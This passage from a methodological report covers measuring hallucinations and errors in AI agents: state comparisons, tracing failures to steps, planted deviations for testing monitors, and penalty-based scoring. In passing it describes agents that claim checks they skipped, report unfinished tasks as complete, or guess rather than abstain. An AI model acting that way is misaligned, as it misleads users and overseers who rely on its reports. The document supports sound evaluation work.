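
The judge, o4-mini, is another source of uncertainty. Its verdicts matched human labels on about 76% of 160 responses. Small differences between models therefore mean little, including the gap between GPT-4o's 33.9% and the 32.4% of Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller open model.

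Stopping after one action makes the comparison fair, but the evaluator can't see what happens next. One agent might click on a nonexistent button, get an error message and correct itself, while another might send a password to the wrong person, and both would get the same score. Letting each model continue from the saved point would show which errors it catches, but the evaluator would then need a working environment, not just a saved record.

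### Comparing the system before and after

For tasks that change something, the evaluator can ignore the agent's account and check the result. Pysklo and colleagues copy the service's database tables before and after each run, then list every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. Each of the 224 tasks comes with a list of expected changes. The agent fails the task if it makes any other change, except in fields that vary from run to run, such as timestamps.

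In one task, for example, the agent must find two copies of a text about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled one, and tag the other. An agent that deleted both copies would fail, even though it had carried out the requested deletion.

Without documentation, the pass rate ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 76% for DeepSeek V3.2. Documentation for the relevant service raised the average pass rate by 7 percentage points and lowered the share of runs with a hallucination by 21.2 points. In the hub task, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero without documentation and full marks with it. Box introduced its hub functions in July 2025, after most of the tested models' training data ended, so those models had probably never seen them. This helps explain why documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on hub tasks but only 3.4 on the other Box tasks. Testing an agent without the documentation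 it would have in deployment is therefore likely to overstate its error rate, especially for recent features.

Comparing the final state with the correct one doesn't require a language model as judge, and an agent can't pass by describing its work well. But the method requires a task with a known correct result, so it doesn't work for an open-ended research report. It also can't identify the false assumption behind a wrong change, and it may miss errors that the agent reverses before the end. For example, an agent could send a confidential message to the wrong channel and delete it later. The final state would be correct, although several people might have read the message.

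The agent's closing message isn't part of the database either. An agent that completes the task correctly but tells the user the wrong meeting time will pass, and so will one that claims to have made a check it skipped. The evaluator has to compare the claims in the closing message with both the final state and the run. This is usually simple for anyone who has the records, but users can't do it because they typically see only the message.

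### Tracing a failure to where it began

When the final result is wrong, a developer wants to know which step to fix. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 693 runs from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps each. The final answer was wrong in 443 of them. In one example, an agent confuses three regions called X, Y and Z in its plan, then passes the wrong values to a Python program, which calculates correctly from them. The step to fix is the plan, even though the numbers first go wrong in the program call.

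They define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. Let y(τ) be the answer that run τ produces, y* the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ the run that would follow if someone corrected step t and the agent carried on from there. For a run with a wrong answer, the responsible step is

t* = min{t : y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y*}

This definition works well when one mistake causes the failure. Suppose an agent misreads a date in step 2 and, for unrelated reasons, uses the wrong currency in step 6, and either mistake alone would spoil the answer. If correcting one mistake leaves the other in place, the answer is still wrong and no step meets the definition. An agent may also act differently each time it continues from a corrected step, so which step is identified as responsible can depend on chance.

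Ten annotators read the runs to identify hallucinations and the steps responsible, with help from solutions and suggested explanations drafted by language models. Before discussion, they agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases and on the responsible step in 77.9%. Liu and colleagues then asked 13 language models to find the responsible step. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying the right step in 41.1% of the runs with a wrong answer, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. For errors in tool use, it found the right step only 14.6% of the time, and the average for the five commercial models was 11.6%. A wrong argument in a tool call may look reasonable unless the judge tracks the state the tool was acting on.

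Longer runs were harder. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. Asking GPT-5 to examine the run one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but more than tripled the amount of text it had to process. The extra cost may be worthwhile for a sample of failed runs. Human review is still necessary, because even the better method picks the wrong step more than half the time. (A judge may also mistake one agent's accurate report of another agent's error for a new error, a problem for the validation of graders.)

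Liu and colleagues left out easy runs, those on which four language models agreed about both the verdict and the responsible step. Accuracy could therefore be higher on a developer's own failures than on this collection. The collection also can't be used to estimate how common errors are. It counts a run as hallucinated only if the final answer is wrong, so a run in which the agent invents a fact and later corrects it counts as clean.

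### Planting a deviation at a known point

When evaluators plant an error themselves, annotators don't have to search for where it starts. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test programs that detect when a conversation goes off course. They had two copies of a language model act out service conversations, such as booking an apartment viewing, in which the agent followed a set procedure. They then reran each of the 2,134 conversations from four points, with an instruction that made the agent depart from the procedure. They used four kinds of departure at each point, which produced 36,278 conversations, including the originals.

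Many departures from procedure involve no false statement. An agent pursues the wrong goal if it suggests shared housing to someone who has asked to view a particular apartment, though everything it says may be true. But skipping a step can lead to a factual error. In one example, the agent says a viewing is booked before asking which apartment the customer wants to see. Evaluators should count departures from procedure separately and note which ones led to a false claim.

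One detector learned the usual order of steps from normal conversations and checked each new turn as it arrived. Its estimate of where a conversation first departed from that order was off by 1.94 turns on average, and it raised false alarms on 16% of normal conversations. Llama 3.3 70B, given the whole conversation and the written procedure, was off by 1.83 turns and raised false alarms on 21%. Given the whole conversation without the procedure, it was off by 4.5 turns. Access to the procedure therefore seems to matter more than seeing the whole conversation.

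Burdisso and colleagues tested detectors, so their results don't show how often agents depart from procedures or correct themselves. Departures made on explicit instruction may also be more obvious than natural ones. Still, planted errors are useful for testing any monitor a company intends to rely on, because the evaluator can measure exactly how late the monitor raises an alarm and how many errors it misses.

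### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability p, and something catches the error at once with probability c. The chance that a step leaves behind an uncaught error is p(1 − c), and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − p(1 − c). If the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps avoid an uncaught error is this quantity multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one uncaught error is therefore

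P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

With p at 2%, the results are as follows.

| Steps | Nothing caught | 55% caught at once | 90% caught at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 36% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 98% | 84% | 33% |

The middle column uses roughly the recovery rate from Duan and colleagues' desktop and browser tasks. This is optimistic because those recoveries weren't immediate. In the table, catching 90% of errors has the same effect on P as reducing p from 2% to 0.2%, which may be much harder.

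Errors in real runs are not independent. An early false assumption can make later errors more likely, as in the run with the confused regions. Errors in chats can also recur in later answers. A single mistake, such as having the wrong contract open, may lead an agent to take the wrong client, amount and deadline from it.

Difficulty also varies between tasks. If an agent never errs on the easy half of its tasks and errs at 4% of steps on the hard half, its average error rate is still 2%. If no errors are caught, 87% of the hard runs and none of the easy ones contain an error after 50 steps. That is 43.5% of all runs, compared with 64% if every task had the same 2% rate. The total number of errors is the same, but they are concentrated in fewer runs. A user who can recognise hard tasks in advance could check just those.

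Zhou and colleagues found that two kinds of legal error, mistakes about deadlines and about the route of appeal, occurred in the same run 2.82 times as often as they would have if they were unrelated. This fits both explanations, since one misunderstanding could cause both errors, and a difficult case could produce them separately. Their analysis ignores the order of steps, so it can't show whether one error led to the other.

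Catches aren't independent either. An agent that misunderstands a contract will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its own invoice. But an agent that misses an error at first may find it later, for example when it compares the invoice with bank records. The formula counts that error as uncaught even if the agent repairs it completely.

The number of steps in a run isn't fixed in advance. Errors lead to retries, detours and repairs, and these extra steps create more chances to err. An error may also end a run early, as when an agent reports an unfinished task as complete. Comparing long runs with short ones therefore mixes the effect of length on errors with the effect of errors on length. A better comparison groups tasks by the number of steps a competent agent would need.

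The formula is still useful for planning. To keep the chance of an uncaught error below 10% in a 50-step task, p(1 − c) must be no more than about 0.2%. For the final result, an evaluator should count the runs that contain an uncaught error and compare their share with the formula's prediction. A lower share than predicted suggests that errors are concentrated in certain runs.

### Measuring recovery

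People use "recovery" to mean that an agent noticed an error, repaired the damage or completed the task, but an agent can do one of these without another. When gpt-oss-120b queried Linear for `issueStates`, the service suggested `workflowStates`, and the agent switched to the right name on the next step. It then failed the task because of badly formatted commands. A measure based on whether the run passed would miss this recovery. Pysklo and colleagues report that no run with a wrong choice of function passed, but agents may still have corrected some of those choices.

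They also looked at how agents respond when something goes wrong. Runs in which the agent looked up the correct value scored higher in eight of the nine models, and runs in which it repeated the same action scored lower in eight. Repeating an action may be a sign that the agent is already stuck, so these differences don't show how much changing strategy would help. Woo and colleagues found that agents sometimes should retry after a temporary failure, so repeating an action isn't always a mistake.

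The average delay before an error is caught can mislead, because it leaves out errors that are never caught. Suppose two agents each make 100 errors. Agent A catches 50 of them after one step and misses the rest. Agent B also catches 50 after one step, then another 40 after ten steps. The average delay is one step for A and five for B, even though B caught as many errors as A after one step and 40 more later. The share of all errors caught within a set number of steps gives a fairer comparison. Both agents catch 50% within one step and still 50% within five, but within ten steps B has caught 90% and A only 50%.

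Evaluators also need to examine successful runs. If they study only failures, they will miss most of the errors that agents corrected in time, and their estimate of c will be too low. Reading every step of every run is expensive, but random samples of successful and failed runs, weighted by how common each outcome is, would be enough for an estimate.

### Figures to report together

Five figures cover most of what users need: errors made, errors caught, steps until they were caught, errors left in the final state, and false statements in the final report. The next table gives hypothetical results for two agents that each complete 85 of the same 100 tasks.

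| Per 100 runs | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 40 |
| Errors caught and repaired | 90 | 20 |
| Share of all errors caught within two steps | 85% | 15% |
| Errors left in the final state | 6 | 14 |
| False statements in the final report | 2 | 14 |

Agent D makes fewer than half as many errors as agent C, so it would look better on a count of errors alone, but it leaves more errors in the final state and seldom tells the user about them. Most of agent C's failures are unfinished tasks that it reports as unfinished, which take some of the user's time but don't leave hidden mistakes in the accounts. Agent C is the better choice if its errors are harmless until repaired. If an error can send money or delete files before anyone catches it, agent C's 100 errors matter much more, and the evaluator should count those that took effect before the repair.

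Errors caught and errors left in the final state may not add up to the total number of errors. In the example, agent C made ten errors that nobody caught, but only six affected the final state. The other four could be false assumptions that made no difference on those tasks, such as a wrong belief about a folder that the agent never used. They would still be worth fixing, because they might matter in a slightly different task.

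Each figure needs a stated unit. Counting errors per run favours agents that give up early, while counting errors per step favours agents that take many trivial steps, so it is best to publish both along with the number of steps. As in conversations, one mistake can be counted several times. An agent that copies a wrong currency into 20 invoices has made one error but left 20 in the final state.

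## Scoring correct answers, errors and abstentions

If one agent stops to ask which currency to use and another sends the invoice in the wrong currency, a pass rate counts both as failures, although only the second has put a mistake in the accounts. Accuracy on a question-and-answer test has the same problem, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. To distinguish errors from abstentions, an evaluator has to choose a denominator for the error rate and decide how many points to deduct for each error.

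### Three fractions called the hallucination rate

Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate depends on the definition. Kalai and colleagues divide the wrong answers by all questions, which gives 30%. Bang and colleagues divide them by the questions the system attempted, which gives 33%. AA-Omniscience, the test of specialist knowledge by Jackson and colleagues, divides them by the questions the system did not answer correctly, here the 30 errors and 10 abstentions, which gives 75%.

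The table below shows all three rates for this invented system and for two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly.

| Rate | Wrong answers divided by | Invented system | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per question | All questions | 30% | 21% | 77% |
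| Per answer | Answers given | 33% | 57% | 79% |
| Per miss | Questions not answered correctly | 75% | 25% | 97% |

If the invented system had been given the same questions, its rate per answer would be lower than GPT-5-mini's and its rate per miss far higher. The rate per answer is the likelihood that an answer the user sees is wrong. A company that wants to know how many errors a day's requests will produce needs the rate per question. The rate per miss measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer, which is useful to a developer who wants it to run a search instead.

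The rate per miss is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about AA-Omniscience and other tests, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which can't both be shares of the same total. Under Jackson and colleagues' definition, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

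The rate per miss can also get worse when a system improves. If the invented system learned the answers to the ten questions it had declined, it would have 70 right and 30 wrong, and its rate per miss would rise from 75% to 100% even though it made no new errors. A low rate also does not show that a system knows much. On the original version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. Publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions avoids these problems, because readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

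### The AA-Omniscience index

Jackson and colleagues combine right and wrong answers in one score:

index = 100·(R − W)/(R + P + W + A)

where R is the number of right answers, W wrong ones, P partly correct ones and A abstentions. The index runs from −100 to 100. The invented system scores 60 − 30, or 30. A model that gets as many wrong as right scores 0, and so does a model that declines every question.

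When the test came out in 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation but point out that no real model came close to abstaining on everything. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. Those scores are out of date, but any test that penalizes errors should include constant abstention in its ranking, because the errors of a model that scores below it outweigh its correct answers at that penalty.

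### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a test gives points only for right answers, guessing is a better strategy than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing their birthday with a random date, but earns nothing by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on any test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, because whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. They first made the argument in a 2025 preprint, which Jackson and colleagues cite as a reason for penalising errors, and its current version is the 2026 paper in *Nature*.

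OpenAI's o4-mini scores 4.6 percentage points higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's lower score came from abstaining more often, not from a lack of knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

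GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its earlier answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of the guesses that replaced abstentions were correct. Including these guesses raises the total score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a tenth of the credit for a correct one.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten widely used tests from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some hallucinations, so a model may still score higher by making something up. SWE-bench, a test of coding agents, gives zero both for a fix that doesn't work and for a report that the agent couldn't find a fix.

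Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which models to release. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much, because a model that abstains sensibly would still lose points on all the other tests. They want to change how the main tests score answers instead.

### Penalties and open rubrics

The usual remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. As with the cost formula, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds t = L/(1 + L).

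| Penalty L | Threshold t | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always guess |
| 1 | 50% | Answer if more likely right than wrong |
| 3 | 75% | Answer if at least three times as likely right as wrong |
| 9 | 90% | Answer only if nearly sure |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L again. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they consider it easier to understand. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

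A hidden penalty tests whether a model happens to be as cautious as the evaluator wants. A model tuned for L = 1 will answer too often on a test with L = 9 and too seldom on one with L = 0, even if it perfectly estimates its chance of being correct. An open rubric includes the scoring rule with each question, so the model can adjust. The evaluator can then ask the same questions at several penalties and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. Setting L = 0 and instructing the model to guess still measures accuracy.

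AA-Omniscience lies between these two designs. Jackson and colleagues tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. They don't tell it that an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, so it has to infer whether "confident" means 50% or 95%.

### Testing the incentive on four models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects the decision to adopt a method that reduces errors. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. To apply the method, a model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

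When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42 when it used this check. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. The difference between the scores at L = 0 and L = 1 is the error rate, meaning the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | The check pays if L is above about |
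|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 0.3 |

GPT-5 lost 7 right answers per hundred questions and avoided 30 wrong ones. The last column divides the right answers lost by the wrong answers avoided. At the penalty of 0.44 for code that a test runs at once, the check would be worth having for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, would make almost no difference for Grok 4 and would slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro. (These figures ignore the price of the extra model calls.)

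With an open rubric at L = 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also raised the other three models' scores. The check also no longer reduced accuracy. At L = 0, GPT-5 scored 0.50 without the check and 0.51 with it.

Part of this result comes from the experiment's design. When the rubric ruled out abstention, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a different one, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and so lost no right answers through abstention. A hidden penalty would also have been enough to favour the check at L = 1, since GPT-5's score under the ordinary prompt rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Unlike a hidden penalty, the open rubric lets a system act differently at different penalties, so a developer doesn't have to give up accuracy at one penalty to reduce errors at another.

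Stating the scoring rule helped even without the check. GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt explained how errors would count, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to guess. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

All four models without the check still abstained far too rarely. At L = 3 and L = 9 they scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. A model that followed those instructions well would get far more than 75% of its answers right, because it would be nearly certain of many of them.

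The questions came from SimpleQA, whose writers kept those that earlier models got wrong, so these models might do better on everyday questions. The overconfidence is still a problem, because accurate confidence matters most on difficult questions.

An open rubric can also serve as the reward in training. If every training question carries the same penalty, a model can learn one fixed level of caution, whatever the stated rule. Varying the penalty between questions rewards the model for adjusting its caution to the rule. A developer can train at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, then test at 2 and 6 to check that the model has learned to use the threshold and hasn't just memorised a few instructions. Its accuracy on the questions it answers should rise with the penalty, and its score should stay above zero.

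### When nobody states a threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, and that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use in that respect. A model could follow stated confidence thresholds perfectly in a test and still guess recklessly when a user asks for a drug dose without giving a threshold.

In many products, the developer can supply the missing confidence threshold. A company that runs a legal research tool knows roughly how much a wrong citation harms its users and can put a threshold in the instructions that accompany every request. Evaluators should then test the product with those instructions and score errors at the corresponding penalty. For an agent, the harness could specify a low threshold for editing a draft and a high one for sending a payment.

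A general chatbot has no such number, because the next question could be about a film or chemotherapy. It has to infer the stakes from the request. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. When a question doesn't state a scoring rule, they suggest using penalties that fit its context, but warn that assessing different harms is difficult.

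An evaluator can reduce that difficulty by asking the same factual question in two settings. For example, a user might ask for the maximum load of a particular lift for a pub quiz, or because they are about to move a piano in it. The evaluator doesn't need exact penalties to predict that a sensible system will abstain more often in the second case. If a system abstains equally often in both cases, but more often when the prompt states a threshold, it can control its guessing but doesn't recognise when it should.

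### How the penalty changes the ranking

In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on the index, now called the net score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that scores on version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, aren't comparable with scores on the original 6,000, partly because questions that had become too easy were dropped.

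The published figures are enough to score both models at other penalties. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Carbon had a net score of 54 and a rate per miss of 11%. If R is the percentage right and W the percentage wrong, then R − W = 54 and W = 0.11·(100 − R), which gives about 58.6% right and 4.6% wrong. Each score in the table is R − L·W, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

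| Penalty L | Where it comes from | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain accuracy | 68 | 59 |
| 0.44 | Invented case of code that a test runs at once | 58 | 57 |
| 1 | Artificial Analysis' net score | 46 | 54 |
| 3.65 | Invented case of a chat answer that the user doesn't check | −12 | 42 |

The two models switch order at a penalty of about 0.54. At 0.44, Fable leads by less than two points, which could be due to chance on 3,000 questions, but the differences in the other rows are too large for that. For users who don't check their answers, Fable would score below a model that always abstains. At the penalty of 20 for an irreversible action, both models would score below that, and Carbon would score about −33.

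The cost of abstaining also affects the ranking. About 10% of Fable's responses and 37% of Carbon's were neither right nor wrong. If each of those costs the user half a point, Fable leads again at L = 1, by 41 to 36. The two models are level when an abstention costs about 0.3. At L = 3.65, Carbon stays well ahead even with a cost of 0.5. (This counts partly correct answers as abstentions.)

A low rate per miss is also not enough to choose a model. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Either of the other two models might be better for a deployment in which abstentions are a serious problem.

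These scores apply several penalties to the same answers, which the models gave without being told which penalty would apply. If the prompt had stated L = 3.65, Fable might have abstained much more and closed part of the gap. A buyer who expects to state a threshold should therefore rerun the questions with that threshold in the prompt. Artificial Analysis has since reported the release of Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may also have changed the ranking.

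Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to one minus the rate per miss. A model with Fable's results would gain almost nothing in this ranking by turning an abstention into a right answer, because the higher rate per miss would cancel nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Using the net score directly would avoid this.

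### Scoring agents that stop

AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, so using its results to choose a coding agent, as the row for L = 0.44 might suggest, is only an illustration. A coding agent can read the documentation or run the program, and a model that guesses less from memory may look things up more. To choose an agent, the evaluator has to measure how often each one gets the right result, makes an error or stops on real agent tasks, with the tools it will have.

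Many tests for agents set the lowest possible score at zero, which creates the same incentive to guess as plain accuracy. AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, has 657 office tasks in simulated business software. Each task has objectives and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. The agent's score on a task is the percentage of objectives it achieves, or zero if it breaks a guardrail.

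An agent that stops immediately also gets zero, so at the start of a task it has no points to lose from a reckless attempt. Once it has achieved 80% of the objectives, a risky step towards the last 20% could gain 20 points or lose 80. The effective penalty has risen from 0 to 4 and the confidence threshold for acting from 0 to 80%, although the possible harm to the customer may be the same. Penalties should depend on the harm, so an agent should lose as many points for a wrong payment in the first step as in the last.

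A scoring rule for agents could give 1 for a correct result, −a for stopping unnecessarily and −L for leaving an error. Suppose a careful agent completes 85 of 100 tasks correctly, stops unnecessarily on 13 and leaves errors in 2, while a bold agent completes 90 correctly and leaves errors in 10. Let a be 0.5. If tests catch most errors at once and L is 0.44, the bold agent scores 85.6 and the careful agent scores 77.6. If errors come to light many steps later and L is 4.05, the careful agent scores 70.4 and the bold agent scores 49.5. The bold agent has the higher pass rate in both cases.

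When a task leaves out essential information, as in the invoice task without a currency, a system that stops to ask for it should earn the full point, and the question should not count as an abstention.

### Partial and hedged answers

Jackson and colleagues ask for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and they grade "25" as partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. The index gives a partly correct answer zero points, the same as an abstention. Such an answer also lowers the rate per miss, because it adds to the denominator but not to the errors. A model could therefore appear more reliable if it rounded off its uncertain numerical answers.

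Whether a system should get credit for a vaguer answer depends on the use. For a court deadline, the year alone would be worth nothing. Suppose instead that the year is worth half a point to the user, and that the system has a 70% chance of giving the right date for an event but a 98% chance of giving the right year. With an error penalty of L = 0.44, the exact date has an expected score of 0.57 and the year 0.48. At L = 3.65, the exact date scores −0.40 and the year 0.42. The year is then the better answer, and a test that gives it no credit would push the system towards a false date or no answer.

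Hedges such as "I would guess" are harder to score, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division of answers into right, wrong and abstained doesn't handle them. If a test counts a hedged answer as an abstention, a system can avoid every penalty for errors by adding "possibly" to each sentence. If the test counts it as an ordinary answer, expressing uncertainty doesn't improve the system's score.

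A useful first check is to compare the accuracy of a system's hedged and unhedged answers. If its plain answers are right 90% of the time and its answers with "probably" are right 55% of the time, the word helps readers judge how likely an answer is to be correct, which it would not do if both groups were right 75% of the time.

The penalty for a hedged error should depend on how users react to the hedge. If users caught 60% of errors instead of 30% when the unchecked chat answer included the word "probably", the penalty for a hedged error would be 2.3 instead of 3.65. An evaluator needs evidence from users before applying the lower penalty.

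### Scoring stated confidence

A test can also ask the system to state how likely each answer is to be right. Expected calibration error measures whether these percentages match the results. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that was right:

ECE = Σ (n_g/n)·|confidence_g − accuracy_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and n the total. If a system claims 90% confidence on 100 answers and gets 60 right, its error is 0.3.

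Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if its answers are all wrong, and the maximum error if they are all right. They add that many products would do better to withhold the always-wrong model's answers, because some users ignore low-confidence warnings. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and most models had an error above 70% when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it. This is evidence of severe overconfidence, but it doesn't show how many false answers the models would give if they could abstain.

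(Kalai and colleagues also use "calibration" for something else, the match between the probabilities that a model assigns to texts and how often such texts occur in its training data. A model fresh from pre-training can be well calibrated in that sense and still state false birthdays.)

Calibration error also does not measure how well a system's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two systems each get 60 of 100 questions right. One always states 60% confidence. The other states 90% on half of the questions and gets 45 of them right, and states 30% on the other half and gets 15 right. Both have a calibration error of zero. At L = 3, the first system should decline everything and score 0, while the second can answer only the 50 questions where it states 90% confidence and score 45 − 3·5, or 30.

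The Brier score does distinguish them. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

B = (1/n)·Σ (qᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. The first system scores 0.24 and the second 0.15. The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected value of its term in the sum is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

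which is lowest when q equals p. A system can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1, so it is a poor guide when errors do serious harm. Suppose half of a system's answers are 99% likely to be right and the other half 90%. One version gives the correct probability for each answer, and another gives 94.5% for every answer. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.050 and 0.052. With the penalty of 20 for an irreversible action, the threshold for acting is just above 95%. The version that always gives 94.5% never acts and scores 0, while the other acts on the safer half and averages about 0.40 per question. Developers who know a deployment's penalty should therefore compare systems at that penalty and use the Brier score mainly when different users of the same system need different thresholds.

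## Checking the grader

A language model used as a judge makes its own factual errors, and a larger test doesn't correct their effect on the measured error rate.

### How judges go wrong

A judge can reject a correct reference. In HalluHard's legal conversations, a model cited *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a 2003 appeals court decision. The judge found the decision online but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers, so it rejected the reference. A human annotator checked the numbers and found them correct. Fan and colleagues report that such mistakes most often happened because searches returned too little evidence.

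SAFE also reached wrong verdicts because it relied on search snippets. In half of the cases where it misjudged a claim that HalluHard's judge got right, it had too little context. In the rest, the two judges applied different standards for how closely a source's wording had to match the claim.

Judges can also be too lenient. One model cited a trademark decision about the name "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on puns and double meanings. HalluHard's judge accepted the claim, but the annotator found that the rule went well beyond the opinion.

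A judge repeats any mistakes in the answer key it is given, and if it works from a list of known errors, it misses any that aren't listed. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for his own biography and marked the false statements himself. He then gave five judges the full list of errors and asked which ones appeared in each text. Gemini 3 Pro Preview found 88% of the errors present, and 99% of its flags were correct, while GPT-4o-mini found 34%, with 25% of its flags correct. The ranking is rough because the figures come from one man's biography. They also measure only how well a judge matches a text to a list, which is easier than finding an unlisted error.

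Agents' runs are harder to judge than text. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in factual passages and in agents' runs, then tested 14 models as detectors. A model could answer "uncertain" for half a point. The best score was about 85% on passages, 72% on English runs and 65% on Chinese runs. Most models scored close to 50% on the Chinese runs, about what guessing would achieve. The models almost never chose "uncertain" on runs, even though their verdicts there were less reliable. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, but a judge validated on chat answers needs a separate check before it grades agents.

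### Agreement with people in HalluHard

To test HalluHard's judge, two postgraduate students independently labelled the claims in ten answers to research questions. Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with the students' consensus.

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists as cited | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
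| HalluHard's judge with the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI judge with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge scored highest on support, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI judge. But the test covered only some 120 claims. If the claims were independent, the 95% interval for its score of 87.9% would run from about 81% to 93%. Claims from the same answer tend to share a topic and sources, so the true uncertainty is larger. With 12 claims per answer and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the margin grows from about 6 points either way to more than 8. The lead over the OpenAI judge is three or four claims and could easily be due to chance.

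The students disagreed with each other mainly because they applied different standards. One wanted the claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. A judge can't agree fully with both, so a clearer written rule might raise agreement more than a better model would.

Agreement also depends on how common failures are. If 84% of claims fail, as with Claude Opus 4.5's research answers without search, a useless judge that failed everything would agree with people 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

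κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the judge and the human graders each fail 84% of claims, they would agree on 73% by chance, so 87.9% agreement gives a kappa of 0.55. If each fails half the claims, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.76.

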